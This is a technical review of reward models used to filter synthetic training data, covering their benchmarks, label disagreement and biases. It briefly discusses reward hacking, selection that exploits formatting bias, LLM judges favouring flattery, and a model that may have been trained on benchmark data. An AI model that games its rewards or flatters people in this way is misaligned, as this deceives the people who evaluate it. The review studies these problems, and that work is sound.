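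The subtraction shifted the selection from prompts with good responses to prompts with poor ones. Between 29 and 102 fewer of the 454 selected responses came from the third of prompts whose responses people had rated highest. The raw averages therefore contained information about which prompts had good responses. This was true even of the three models trained on pairs, whose loss did not directly reward it, probably because the features that separate good responses from bad ones are often the same across prompts.

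Subtracting the score of one reference response, as Magpie does with the base model's response, lowered the ratings by 0.08 to 0.33 points. This margin is therefore a poor way to select the responses that people rate highest. But Magpie used it to find responses that a model could still learn from, and HelpSteer's ratings don't measure that. A small fine-tuning test in *Poolwise* detected no difference between data selected with raw scores and data selected with adjusted scores.

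Other kinds of quality gave similar results. In a pool of 500 news articles with eight summaries each, the measure of quality was the share of a reference summary's facts that a summary contained. Subtraction lowered the result for five of the six models, four of them clearly, and hardly changed ArmoRM's. On IFEval, it lowered the share of selected responses that met the constraints by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. It also lowered the average rating of the HelpSteer responses that LLM judges selected, by 0.10 from 3.23 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.22 from 3.26 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

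A less drastic correction would give the prompt's average score its own weight instead of removing it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted such weights to the human ratings for half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. The results differed from those with raw scores by −0.011 to +0.018, which is no real improvement.

Selection between prompts could still improve a lot. The researchers kept each reward model's ranking of responses within a prompt but used the human ratings to decide how many responses to take from each prompt. This would have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings within prompts as well would have added only 0.04 to 0.06. The first gain is probably too optimistic, because each rating came from one annotator and some high ratings are due to chance, which no reward model could predict.

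There is weaker evidence that developers would choose a different reward model if they tested pooled selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose among nine models on half of the prompts, once by within-prompt accuracy and once by the quality of the selection, and then swapped the halves. Choosing by selection quality gained 0.04 points on average. But both rules chose ArmoRM in one half, so the gain comes from one different choice in the other. The gain also disappeared when they left out the 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating.

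### Moving a threshold to new data

A developer who reuses a score threshold on a new dataset may keep a different share of the responses. For each of the six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept 30% of the responses on one half of HelpSteer. These thresholds kept between 26% and 35% of the responses on the other half. On HelpSteer2, they kept between 46% and 60% for five of the models and about 32% for the older Skywork model.

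This doesn't necessarily mean that the scores drifted, because the HelpSteer2 responses may have been better. For the five models, the responses kept from HelpSteer2 had average ratings between 3.19 and 3.37, about the same as those kept from HelpSteer. With this threshold, average quality thus stayed roughly steady while the amount of data nearly doubled. But the share of bad responses, those rated below 2, rose from at most 3% to between 3% and 9%. The two datasets also had different annotators and rating procedures, so a 3 in one may not equal a 3 in the other. A developer who needs a fixed amount of data should reset the threshold for each dataset and check a sample of the responses it keeps.

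### Do reward models exaggerate the differences between prompts?

The variance of a set of scores has a part that comes from differences between prompts and a part that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The between-prompt share is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{variance between prompts}}{\text{variance between prompts} + \text{variance within prompts}}$$

It is 0 if responses to the same prompt are no more alike in score than responses to different prompts, and 1 if all the responses to a prompt have the same score.

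On HelpSteer, the share is 0.26 for human ratings and between 0.45 and 0.65 for the 18 reward models and open LLM judges that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested. On HelpSteer2, it is about zero for human ratings and between 0.34 and 0.64 for the six main reward models. The models' scores therefore depend more on the prompt than human ratings do.

These figures may overstate the excess. Random errors in an annotator's ratings of individual responses add variance within prompts, which lowers the human share. Correcting for this raises the HelpSteer figure to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable a single annotator is assumed to be, and the top of that range overlaps with the models' figures. HelpSteer2's annotators rated the two responses to each prompt in succession and may have scored them partly against each other, which would hide real differences between prompts.

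Some of the differences in scores between prompts look like error. On HelpSteer2's single-turn prompts, 17 reward models and judges all gave lower average scores to responses to longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings hardly differed. For 10 of them, the drop was clearly larger than the difference in human ratings. A filter that pools these scores across prompts would remove too many responses to long prompts, which often contain the detailed requests that a developer wants to keep.

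There is other evidence that the prompt averages are useful. The researchers split each HelpSteer prompt's four responses into two halves, then compared the reward models' average score for one half with the average human rating of the other. The correlation was 0.22 to 0.31, compared with 0.38 when human ratings were used for both halves. Reward scores for one half therefore helped predict human ratings of the other, though less well than human ratings did.

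They also replaced every prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." and scored the responses again. Responses to the same original prompt still had similar scores, presumably because they share a subject and format. But the correlation between average scores and average human ratings, which had been between 0.40 and 0.58, fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The text of the responses alone can produce large score differences between prompts, but the differences that match human ratings depend on how the responses relate to the request.

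A high share of score variance between prompts isn't by itself a reason to reject a reward model. Stretching the top of the scale can change that share even though a filter still keeps the same responses. Adding constants to the scores for some prompts can change which responses the filter keeps, while the variance within each prompt stays the same.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

One remedy for the constants that same-prompt pairs leave undetermined is to collect pairs from different prompts. An annotator sees two prompts, each with one response, and decides which response answers its own prompt better. The constants then no longer cancel. In the example above, the lower-scored response to A has a score of 2 and the higher-scored response to B has a score of 1, so the model predicts a 0.73 probability that the annotator prefers the response to A. After the shift, the scores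 are 2 and 3.5, and the probability is 0.18. Because the two predictions differ, an annotator's choice would be evidence about the shift.

Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons for a different reason, which is that they can make the labels more accurate. They assume that annotators make fewer mistakes when two responses differ more in quality. A language model's responses to different prompts differ more, on average, than its responses to the same prompt. Suppose response quality within each prompt follows a bell curve just wide enough for annotators to label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average response quality varies just as much from prompt to prompt, the difference in quality between responses to different prompts has twice the variance, and annotators label 72.5% of those pairs correctly. Sun and colleagues prove that the advantage holds for a wider class of symmetric,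 single-peaked distributions.

The researchers tested the idea with responses from six language models to two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model with added noise served as the annotator, labelling 40,000 pairs for each setting. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs did better at best-of-n selection than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was largest when the two responses to a prompt were close in quality, and it mostly disappeared when they paired the best of ten responses with the worst.

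This is decent evidence that the pairs are informative, but best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't test pooled selection. The simulated annotator also makes the task look easier than it is. It compares a recipe with a legal explanation using two scores from a reward model whose own constants are in doubt. People may often disagree about such comparisons, or just prefer the more interesting request.

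### Letting annotators reject everything

Another approach is to let annotators choose neither response. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, treat "neither" as a third option with a fixed score of zero. The probability that an annotator chooses response *i* is then

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

and the probability of "neither" is 1 divided by the same denominator. If two responses score 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.58 for the better one, 0.21 for the other and 0.21 for neither. Adding 2.5 to both scores lowers the probability of "neither" to 0.02. If annotators do reject both responses about a fifth of the time, training will penalise the shift.

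A positive score now means that a response is more likely than not to be acceptable, so zero is a natural threshold for a filter. But the scores still aren't on one absolute scale. Rho and Lee assume that people's standards depend on the prompt, with a higher standard for a factual question than for a creative one, and the model scores each response relative to the standard for its own prompt. If a poem and a medical answer both score 2, they exceed their respective standards by the same amount, which may or may not be what a data filter needs.

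The method depends on how often annotators actually reject both responses, so developers shouldn't rebalance the data. Suppose annotators choose "neither" in 10% of cases and each response in 45%, and a developer resamples the data so that "neither" makes up 20% and each response 40%. Under Rho and Lee's formula, this lowers every score by about 0.81, which would push some acceptable responses below zero.

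Rho and Lee tested the method on a small scale. A language model with 270 million parameters continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier with added noise stood in for the annotators. Positive text counted as acceptable. In ordinary best-of-32 selection on 1,000 prompts, 210 of the chosen responses were unacceptable even though the reward model scored them above zero. This number fell to 63 when they sampled in two batches of 16, used stricter thresholds, and accepted nothing if no response passed. The same reward model made both selections, so the improvement shows the value of stricter thresholds and of being able to reject every response. Rho and Lee didn't compare this reward model with one trained on ordinary pairs, and sentiment is a much simpler property than quality.

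Larger datasets with such labels could already exist. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could mark both responses as invalid, but Rho and Lee point out that the developers removed those cases when they cleaned the data.

### Learning from satisfied and dissatisfied users

People who use chatbots often reveal what they thought of a response in their next message. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used such reactions from WildChat to train a reward model without preference pairs. A language model sorted users' follow-up messages into five levels, from explicit rejection through error correction, neutral messages and positive engagement to explicit satisfaction. In a sample of 10,000 messages, about 82% expressed no opinion, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. The researchers therefore counted relevant follow-up questions as positive engagement, although a user may also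 ask one because the answer was incomplete. Dropping the neutral messages left 186,000 examples on four levels.

WildReward learns three probabilities for each response, namely that its level *y* is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score adds them up:

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Each label rates one response on a scale shared by all prompts, so shifting the scores for one prompt would make the predicted probabilities wrong and raise the loss. Unlike ordinary rating regression, this method doesn't assume that the steps between levels are equal.

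The labels can be unfair to a response, because users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues corrected only 572 such labels, but without the correction, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on test pairs where refusing was right fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

The WildReward paper tested whether scores are comparable across prompts, using 948 responses from conversations left out of training, each labelled positive or negative. It measured how often a randomly chosen positive response scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, usually to a different prompt. WildReward clearly beat the reward models trained on preference pairs, but it had an advantage because the test labels came from the same source and almost the same procedure as its training labels. Part of its lead may come from having learned how WildChat users express satisfaction,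 rather than from scores that are more comparable across prompts.

Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to choose the pairs for online DPO with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The trained model had a length-controlled win rate of 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 37.9% when ArmoRM chose the pairs. This result supports WildReward's ranking of responses to the same prompt, which is all DPO uses.

*Poolwise* provides a more independent test of the common scale. On HelpSteer, the 8-billion-parameter WildReward selected responses with an average rating of 3.24, no better than the six main reward models, whose selections averaged 3.20 to 3.33. Three of those six were trained only on pairs of responses to the same prompt.

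## How often do reward models agree with people and with checkable facts?

On everyday chatbot conversations, the best reward models agree with a user's choice between two responses about 70% of the time. When one response is correct and the other is wrong, they pick the correct one about 75% of the time. Yet several reward models score above 90% on the best-known benchmark. Much of this difference comes from how researchers choose the test pairs.

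### Disagreement between annotators sets a ceiling

The usual test uses preference pairs that the reward model didn't see in training. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, and guessing gives 50%.

Accuracy can't reach 100% if people disagree about which response is better. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, cite an agreement rate of only about 63% for a well-known Anthropic preference dataset. If a share *p* of annotators prefer one response, two of them agree with probability

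$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If every pair were equally contentious, 63% agreement would mean that about 75% of annotators side with the majority on each pair. A reward model that always picked the majority's favourite would then match only about 75% of individual labels. If some pairs were unanimous and the rest were toss-ups, it would match only 63%. An accuracy of 70% on such data could therefore be close to the best possible.

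The disagreement goes beyond small differences in strictness. Wang, He and colleagues found that 24% of responses in HelpSteer2 had both low and high helpfulness ratings from individual annotators. In MultiPref, where several people compare each pair, annotators took opposite sides on 46% of pairs. They agreed much more about harm, with fully consistent judgements in 87% of cases.

Researchers built a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. When they left out the 30% of pairs with the least certain scores, the model's accuracy on one set of helpfulness comparisons rose from 81% to 88%. Its mistakes were therefore concentrated in the pairs with the least certain scores.

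### RewardBench

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the benchmark behind most of the accuracy figures in earlier sections. Its pairs have a fairly clear answer, which avoids much of the disagreement. The chat pairs come from existing human preferences, and the hard chat pairs include adversarial examples. The safety pairs test whether a reward model scores refusals higher when a request is harmful but not when refusing is needless. The reasoning pairs compare correct and buggy code, or correct and incorrect maths.

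ArmoRM scored 89.0 overall in 2024, but its category scores ranged from 76.8% on hard chat to 97.3% on reasoning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) gives 90.8 for the same model because that figure leaves out the older test sets. ArmoRM ranked first on the list that RLHFlow published with it, but by September 2025 it ranked 24th on the leaderboard, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026).

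*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on RewardBench as close to saturation. In a comparison in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the highest scores were 99.2% for chat, 91.4% for hard chat, 92.8% for safety and 97.3% for reasoning. A different model led each category, with ArmoRM still best at reasoning.

Some of the remaining errors are in the benchmark. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested 114 models on seven benchmarks and flagged an item if stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to match its label. Among pairs on which the models disagreed, they flagged 13% of RewardBench's chat pairs, 10% of its hard chat pairs and under 1% of its reasoning pairs. In one pair about Japanese business etiquette, the response labelled as better claims that women are expected to take the lead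 in meetings. Across all seven benchmarks, an LLM judge classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished requests from real users, so reward models are unlikely to have trained on them. In five of the six categories, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

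The table compares two generations of Skywork reward models with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Malik and colleagues used as an LLM judge.

| Category | What the good response does | Skywork, 2024 (%) | Skywork V2, 2025 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Avoids factual errors | 69.9 | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | Meets a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 42.5 | 66.3 | 61.9 |
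| Maths | Gets the right answer | 62.8 | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | Refuses or complies as appropriate | 93.3 | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | Answers the question asked | 96.2 | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | Gives one of several correct answers | 74.1 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | 73.1 | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Both Skywork models in the table are 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The ties category uses requests with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. A filter that strongly preferred "red" to "green" would make a dataset less varied without making it more accurate.

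"Quality" in this benchmark mostly means correctness and compliance with the request. Code checks whether responses follow the precise instructions, and one model wrote all four responses to each of those prompts so that their general quality is similar. Malik and colleagues checked every maths example by hand. The factuality labels are less certain because they come from two LLM judges. The researchers dropped the examples on which the judges disagreed, about 30%, but both judges could still have made the same mistake on the rest.

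Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Some of this drop comes from having four candidates. A reward model that wins 90% of its pairwise comparisons would rank the good response first only 73% of the time if the three comparisons were independent. Label errors may also contribute, since Land and Bikel flagged 21% of the precise instruction items.

In the 2026 comparison by Wang, He and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest score on every benchmark. It scored 78.2% on RewardBench 2, while ArmoRM scored 66.5%. The general-purpose LLM judges in both comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

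A high average can also hide a serious weakness. *VERA* (2026) describes an LLM judge with 8 billion parameters whose safety accuracy fell from 81% to 50% after further training on general preference data, while it improved in the other five categories.

### Overlap between training and test data

A benchmark score can be misleading if the reward model was trained on the test questions. This happened with the first Skywork preference dataset, where some of the synthetic Magpie prompts overlapped with prompts in RewardBench. The chat models that wrote the Magpie prompts may have memorised public prompts and reproduced them.

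The developers then released a cleaned version of the dataset and trained new reward models on it. The overlap seems to have made little difference to the scores. As of September 2025, the new 27-billion-parameter model ranked fourth on the RewardBench leaderboard, two places above the original. On RewardBench 2, the new model scored 75.3% and the original 75.8%.

There is more reason to worry about Skywork V2, the top model in the table above. Land and Bikel found that it agreed with 78% of the preference labels they had flagged as probably wrong, compared with 38% for other reward models. It may have been trained on the benchmarks' data, or its developers may have relied too much on public benchmarks when choosing data and models. Skywork hasn't released the training data, so outsiders can't check. If 10% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, agreeing with 40 percentage points more of them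 adds 4 points to the total score, twice Skywork V2's lead over the runner-up on RewardBench 2.

### Why 80% accuracy doesn't mean 80% good data

An accuracy of 80% means that the reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score 80% of the time. The share of good responses in a filtered dataset also depends on how many of the original responses were good.

Suppose the scores of good and bad responses follow bell curves of equal width, and a random good response scores higher than a random bad one 80% of the time. A developer keeps the highest-scoring 30% of the pool. If half of the pool is good, about 81% of the selected responses are good. If 20% of the pool is good, that share falls to 43%, and if 80% is good, it rises to 96%.

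This example is simplified because it applies one accuracy figure to the whole pool. A reward model's accuracy can differ between comparing responses to the same prompt and comparing responses to different prompts. A correct ranking also counts as a success on a benchmark even if both responses are bad and a developer wouldn't want to train on either.

In best-of-n selection, the best response must score higher than every alternative. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, measured accuracy on pairs and on sets of four using the same data. The best reward model picked the right response in 70% of pairs, but ranked it first among four only 49% of the time. That figure would have been 34% if the three comparisons had been independent. It is higher because a response that scores above one alternative is more likely to score above the others.

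### Do benchmark scores predict usefulness?

Malik and colleagues tested whether a high score on RewardBench 2 predicts good best-of-n selection. An 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, covering areas such as maths, code and factual knowledge. Each of 113 reward models then picked one response per prompt. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their picks' average score on the seven benchmarks.

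This is good evidence that the benchmark can separate strong reward models from weak ones. The benchmark is less useful for choosing between two decent ones, since a correlation across a wide range of models can be high even if the order among similar models is unreliable. For example, one reward model scored 60.0 on RewardBench 2 and 53.6 in best-of-n selection, while another scored 68.7 on the benchmark but only 52.4 in selection. Malik and colleagues also deliberately chose a fairly weak response generator, because stronger ones gave so many correct responses that choosing between responses mattered less. The same would be true of much synthetic data.

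Reinforcement learning gave quite different results. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu model, which initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, with each of 17 reward models. Nine of these, with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.7, raised the average to about 60. The reward model with the highest score, 72.9, raised it only to 54.5. It was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tülu model, and the other two built on Llama Instruct also did poorly. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the training recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

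Other researchers have questioned accuracy as a measure of reward models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) notes that there was little evidence that accuracy on a fixed set of pairs predicts results after training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that accuracy treats all scoring errors as harmful, although errors can affect training in different ways.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran an experiment closer to how developers make synthetic preference data. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each of nine reward models, the researchers paired the model's top-ranked response to every prompt with one of random rank. They trained a separate copy of Llama on each set of pairs with DPO, then put the trained copies on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous chatbots, and collected 12,190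 votes.

Training Llama with the best reward model raised its Arena score from 1178 to 1216. Training with ArmoRM raised it to 1189, which is within the margin of error. Four other reward models led to scores between 1172 and 1176, no better than Llama's score before training. One of the four was Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which was about 92% accurate on RewardBench.

Frick and colleagues used these results to validate their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, half of which consists of 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena. A reward model's accuracy on these votes best predicted how well the trained chatbot did. The benchmark correlated at 0.77 with the Arena results, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because one weak area is enough to spoil part of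 the training data.

These correlations are uncertain. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also tried many metrics, and they chose models that did well on RewardBench, which left less variation for RewardBench to explain. The experiment does show that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee useful preference pairs.

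Users' real votes are hard for reward models to predict. ArmoRM matched 60.6% of them, barely more than the 59.8% matched by a simple baseline that favours longer responses. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B reached 70.6% in the comparison by Wang, He and colleagues. Some of the remaining errors must come from disagreement between users, but it is unknown how many.

### Mathematics, code and facts

The other half of Preference Proxy Evaluations tests correctness. A language model answered each question 32 times, and Frick and colleagues checked the answers against a known solution or with code. They then paired correct responses with incorrect ones. The table shows how often several reward models and an LLM judge ranked the correct one higher.

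| | Knowledge (%) | Maths (%) | Advanced science (%) | Code (%) | Instruction constraints (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 77 | 79 | 59 | 68 | 62 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as LLM judge | 81 | 86 | 63 | 54 | 58 | 68 |
| ArmoRM | 66 | 71 | 57 | 54 | 58 | 61 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 70 | 65 | 57 | 49 | 63 | 61 |
| Baseline that favours length | 48 | 50 | 48 | 31 | 52 | 46 |

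ArmoRM's 54% on code is barely better than guessing, although it scored 97.3% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs. This is probably because the same model wrote both responses in each pair here, so they look alike and the mistakes are typical of a language model. A developer who filters synthetic code faces the same problem, so these results are a better guide than RewardBench's.

The length baseline matched users' votes almost as often as ArmoRM did, but the baseline picked the wrong answer more often than the right one. High agreement with users therefore isn't evidence that a reward model can recognise correct answers.

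Newer models judge correctness better. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 75.1% on the same correctness tests. On JudgeBench, which pairs right and wrong answers to difficult questions, it scored 73.4%, while ArmoRM scored 53.2%. Generative reward models, which write out an assessment first, have scored higher still. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such model scored 82.0% on JudgeBench and 87.1% on RM-Bench, a benchmark that also varies the style of the responses. Even 82% accuracy would leave many wrong answers in a dataset of hard problems.

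### The right answer for the wrong reason

A model can also pick the better response for a bad reason. Scalar reward models output scores without explanations, so researchers have studied this problem in LLM judges and generative reward models.

Wang, Liu and colleagues split the written reasons that human annotators gave for their preferences into separate points. They then asked 19 language models for a verdict and five reasons, and used another model to count how many of the human points each list covered.

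In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100, which the annotators took to mean characters. They preferred the second response, mainly because the first left out the game's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second response, but o3 gave three of the annotators' four reasons and o3-mini gave none of them. Instead, o3-mini praised the emoji in the second response and criticised the first for not mentioning a character count, without checking the length of either.

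The two models had similar accuracy over the whole test, but o3-mini's reasons matched the human ones only about half as well as the other model's did. Even the best models covered about 40% of the points people made.

Training a reward model on verdicts alone can make its judgements on individual criteria less accurate. Chen and colleagues trained a generative reward model that compares two responses on several criteria before it gives a verdict. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, verdict accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the accuracy of the judgements on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. When they also rewarded those judgements and used reference criteria as guidance during training, verdict accuracy reached 76.7% and accuracy on individual criteria reached 65.8%.

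A model whose reasons differ from the annotators' may still have judged well, because it may have noticed something valid that they left out. Its written reasons may also differ from the ones that determined its verdict. Still, a judge that relies on emoji or on a response's own claim to be short will make mistakes when a bad response has those features, and its benchmark accuracy may not show this.

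### Differences in taste and language

In most benchmarks, one response counts as better for everyone. Zhou and Li designed RMGAP to test whether reward models can adapt to what a particular user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then four versions of the request, each suited to one of the responses. In a task about armed robbery, a short, formal response suits someone who wants a precise legal definition, while a longer, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

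A reward model that always scored the same style highest would be right for one request in four. The best of the 24 models that Zhou and Li tested was right about half the time (56% for chat and 42% for reasoning tasks). Reward models' scores therefore reflect the request, but not reliably. The test is easier than real use in one respect, because its requests make the desired style fairly clear. Many users never say what style they want, and a reward model can't infer it from the prompt alone.

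Less is known about languages other than English. Reward models were less accurate outside English on M-RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark by Gureja and colleagues that extends RewardBench to other languages. Overall averages can easily hide such gaps. The votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations cover more than 121 languages, but 55% concern English conversations and only 2% concern Korean ones, so a 20-point drop in a reward model's accuracy in Korean would lower its overall score by only 0.4 points. A developer who wants to filter Korean data would need to test the reward model on Korean pairs.

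## Which irrelevant features raise the score?

Reward models often give higher scores to responses that are longer, contain lists and bold text, sound certain, agree with the user or use mainstream English, even when these features don't improve the response. Better training data has greatly reduced the effects of length and formatting in the newest models, and some now give long responses lower scores. The bias towards agreement has been harder to remove. Filtering a dataset with a reward model that has any of these biases changes the dataset's style, often with little change in its average quality.

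### How a shortcut gets in

A reward model learns whatever separates chosen from rejected responses in its training pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier research finding that the longer response is chosen 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. Some of this preference is justified, because a complete answer takes more words. But length is also easy to detect, so the model can learn to reward length itself.

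A mild imbalance in the labels can become a strong preference in selection. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of pairs and the reward model detects no other difference between the responses. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the longer response scores ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher, which correctly gives it a 0.60 probability of being preferred. But a developer who keeps the higher-scoring response will keep the longer one every time.

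*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that a reward model can develop a significant formatting bias when less than 1% of its training data is biased. Best-of-n selection then easily exploits the bias, because changing a response's format is usually easier than improving its content.

### What people like and what reward models overvalue

People often like lists and detail, so a reward model that favours them isn't necessarily wrong. To tell whether it overvalues a feature, researchers need to compare its choices with people's choices between responses that differ only in that feature.

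Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites instead of using the original, so both should contain any incidental effects of rewriting. In one jargon example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided.

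Models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. But the four reward models in the study disagreed with the human majority on only 12.6% of these pairs, because people liked the lists too. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. Averaged over the five features, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

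All four reward models were trained on the Skywork preference data. In a sample of that data, when only one response in a pair contained jargon, that response was chosen 54.4% of the time. The models favor jargon much more strongly, which is consistent with a small imbalance growing during training.

The disagreement figures are harder to interpret when people are divided. If annotators chose at random, any reward model would disagree with the majority half the time. The reward models disagreed with people on 40.6% of the flattery pairs but chose the flattering version no more often than people did, so the disagreement isn't evidence that they overvalue flattery. LLM judges did overvalue it, choosing the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

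### Length

A solution to a maths problem can be lengthened without changing whether it is correct. For *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) collected a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of school maths problems, then had a language model pad the correct one. The original correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the padded ones 477. A reward model with no length bias would choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether or not it was padded.

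None of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested managed this. An older model from the OpenAssistant project did no better than chance when solutions were their normal length, but chose the correct solution much more often when that solution was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this opposite bias to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long responses.

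A developer therefore needs to test which way a reward model is biased before correcting it, because a length penalty would help with the older model but make the newer ones worse.

### Formatting, and how RM-Bench tests it

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model still scores the right answer above a wrong one that looks better. In one example, a question about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a sentence that correctly said the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

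The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in four areas, each with a right and a wrong response. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the responses, so a reward model can't pick the right one by favouring the output of a stronger model. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors, and people checked both versions. For maths and code, they sampled many solutions and used known answers or unit tests to find a correct and an incorrect one. For safety, the right response refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one that sounds alarming.

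GPT-4o then produced each response in three styles, namely short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In chat, the right responses average 40, 351 and 423 tokens in these styles. Combining three styles of right response with three styles of wrong response gives nine comparisons per prompt:

- In the three Easy comparisons, the right response has the more elaborate style.
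- In the three Normal comparisons, both have the same style.
- In the three Hard comparisons, the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

A reward model that judged only content would be about equally accurate on all three. The table combines results from Liu and colleagues with later results from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

| Reward model | Average (%) | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
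|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 70.1 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 69.5 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| ArmoRM | 69.2 | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.6 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 96.0 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

In 2024, when the wrong answer was better presented, the leading reward model scored the right answer higher less often than the 50% expected from guessing. On these comparisons, labelled Hard, it was right only 28.4% of the time in maths and 30.7% in code. Separate scores for correctness and verbosity didn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues plotted both scores from Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and found that the correctness scores of right and wrong responses were clearly different only in safety, and largely overlapped in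 maths and code.

The best Skywork V2 models score almost as well on Hard comparisons as on Easy ones. The last model in the table, an experimental version with extra training pairs, has the highest score in these comparisons, at 96.0%. Some caution is warranted because Land and Bikel found that a Skywork V2 model agreed unusually often with benchmark labels that were probably wrong. The Qwen version also scores 16 points lower on Hard comparisons than the standard Llama version, so good curated data doesn't remove the bias equally from every base model.

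Other recent results vary widely. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 91.5% for a generative system built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and 84.2% for the same system built on a 122-billion-parameter one. The best 8-billion-parameter model from Chen and colleagues averaged 75.7%, with 93.9% on safety but 64.2% on code.

RM-Bench defines quality as correctness or appropriate refusal, and in its Hard comparisons the response that meets this standard may not be the one people prefer. Someone might reasonably prefer a detailed response with one small error to a 40-token response with none. For a dataset that teaches facts, though, the short response is usually safer.

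### Certainty

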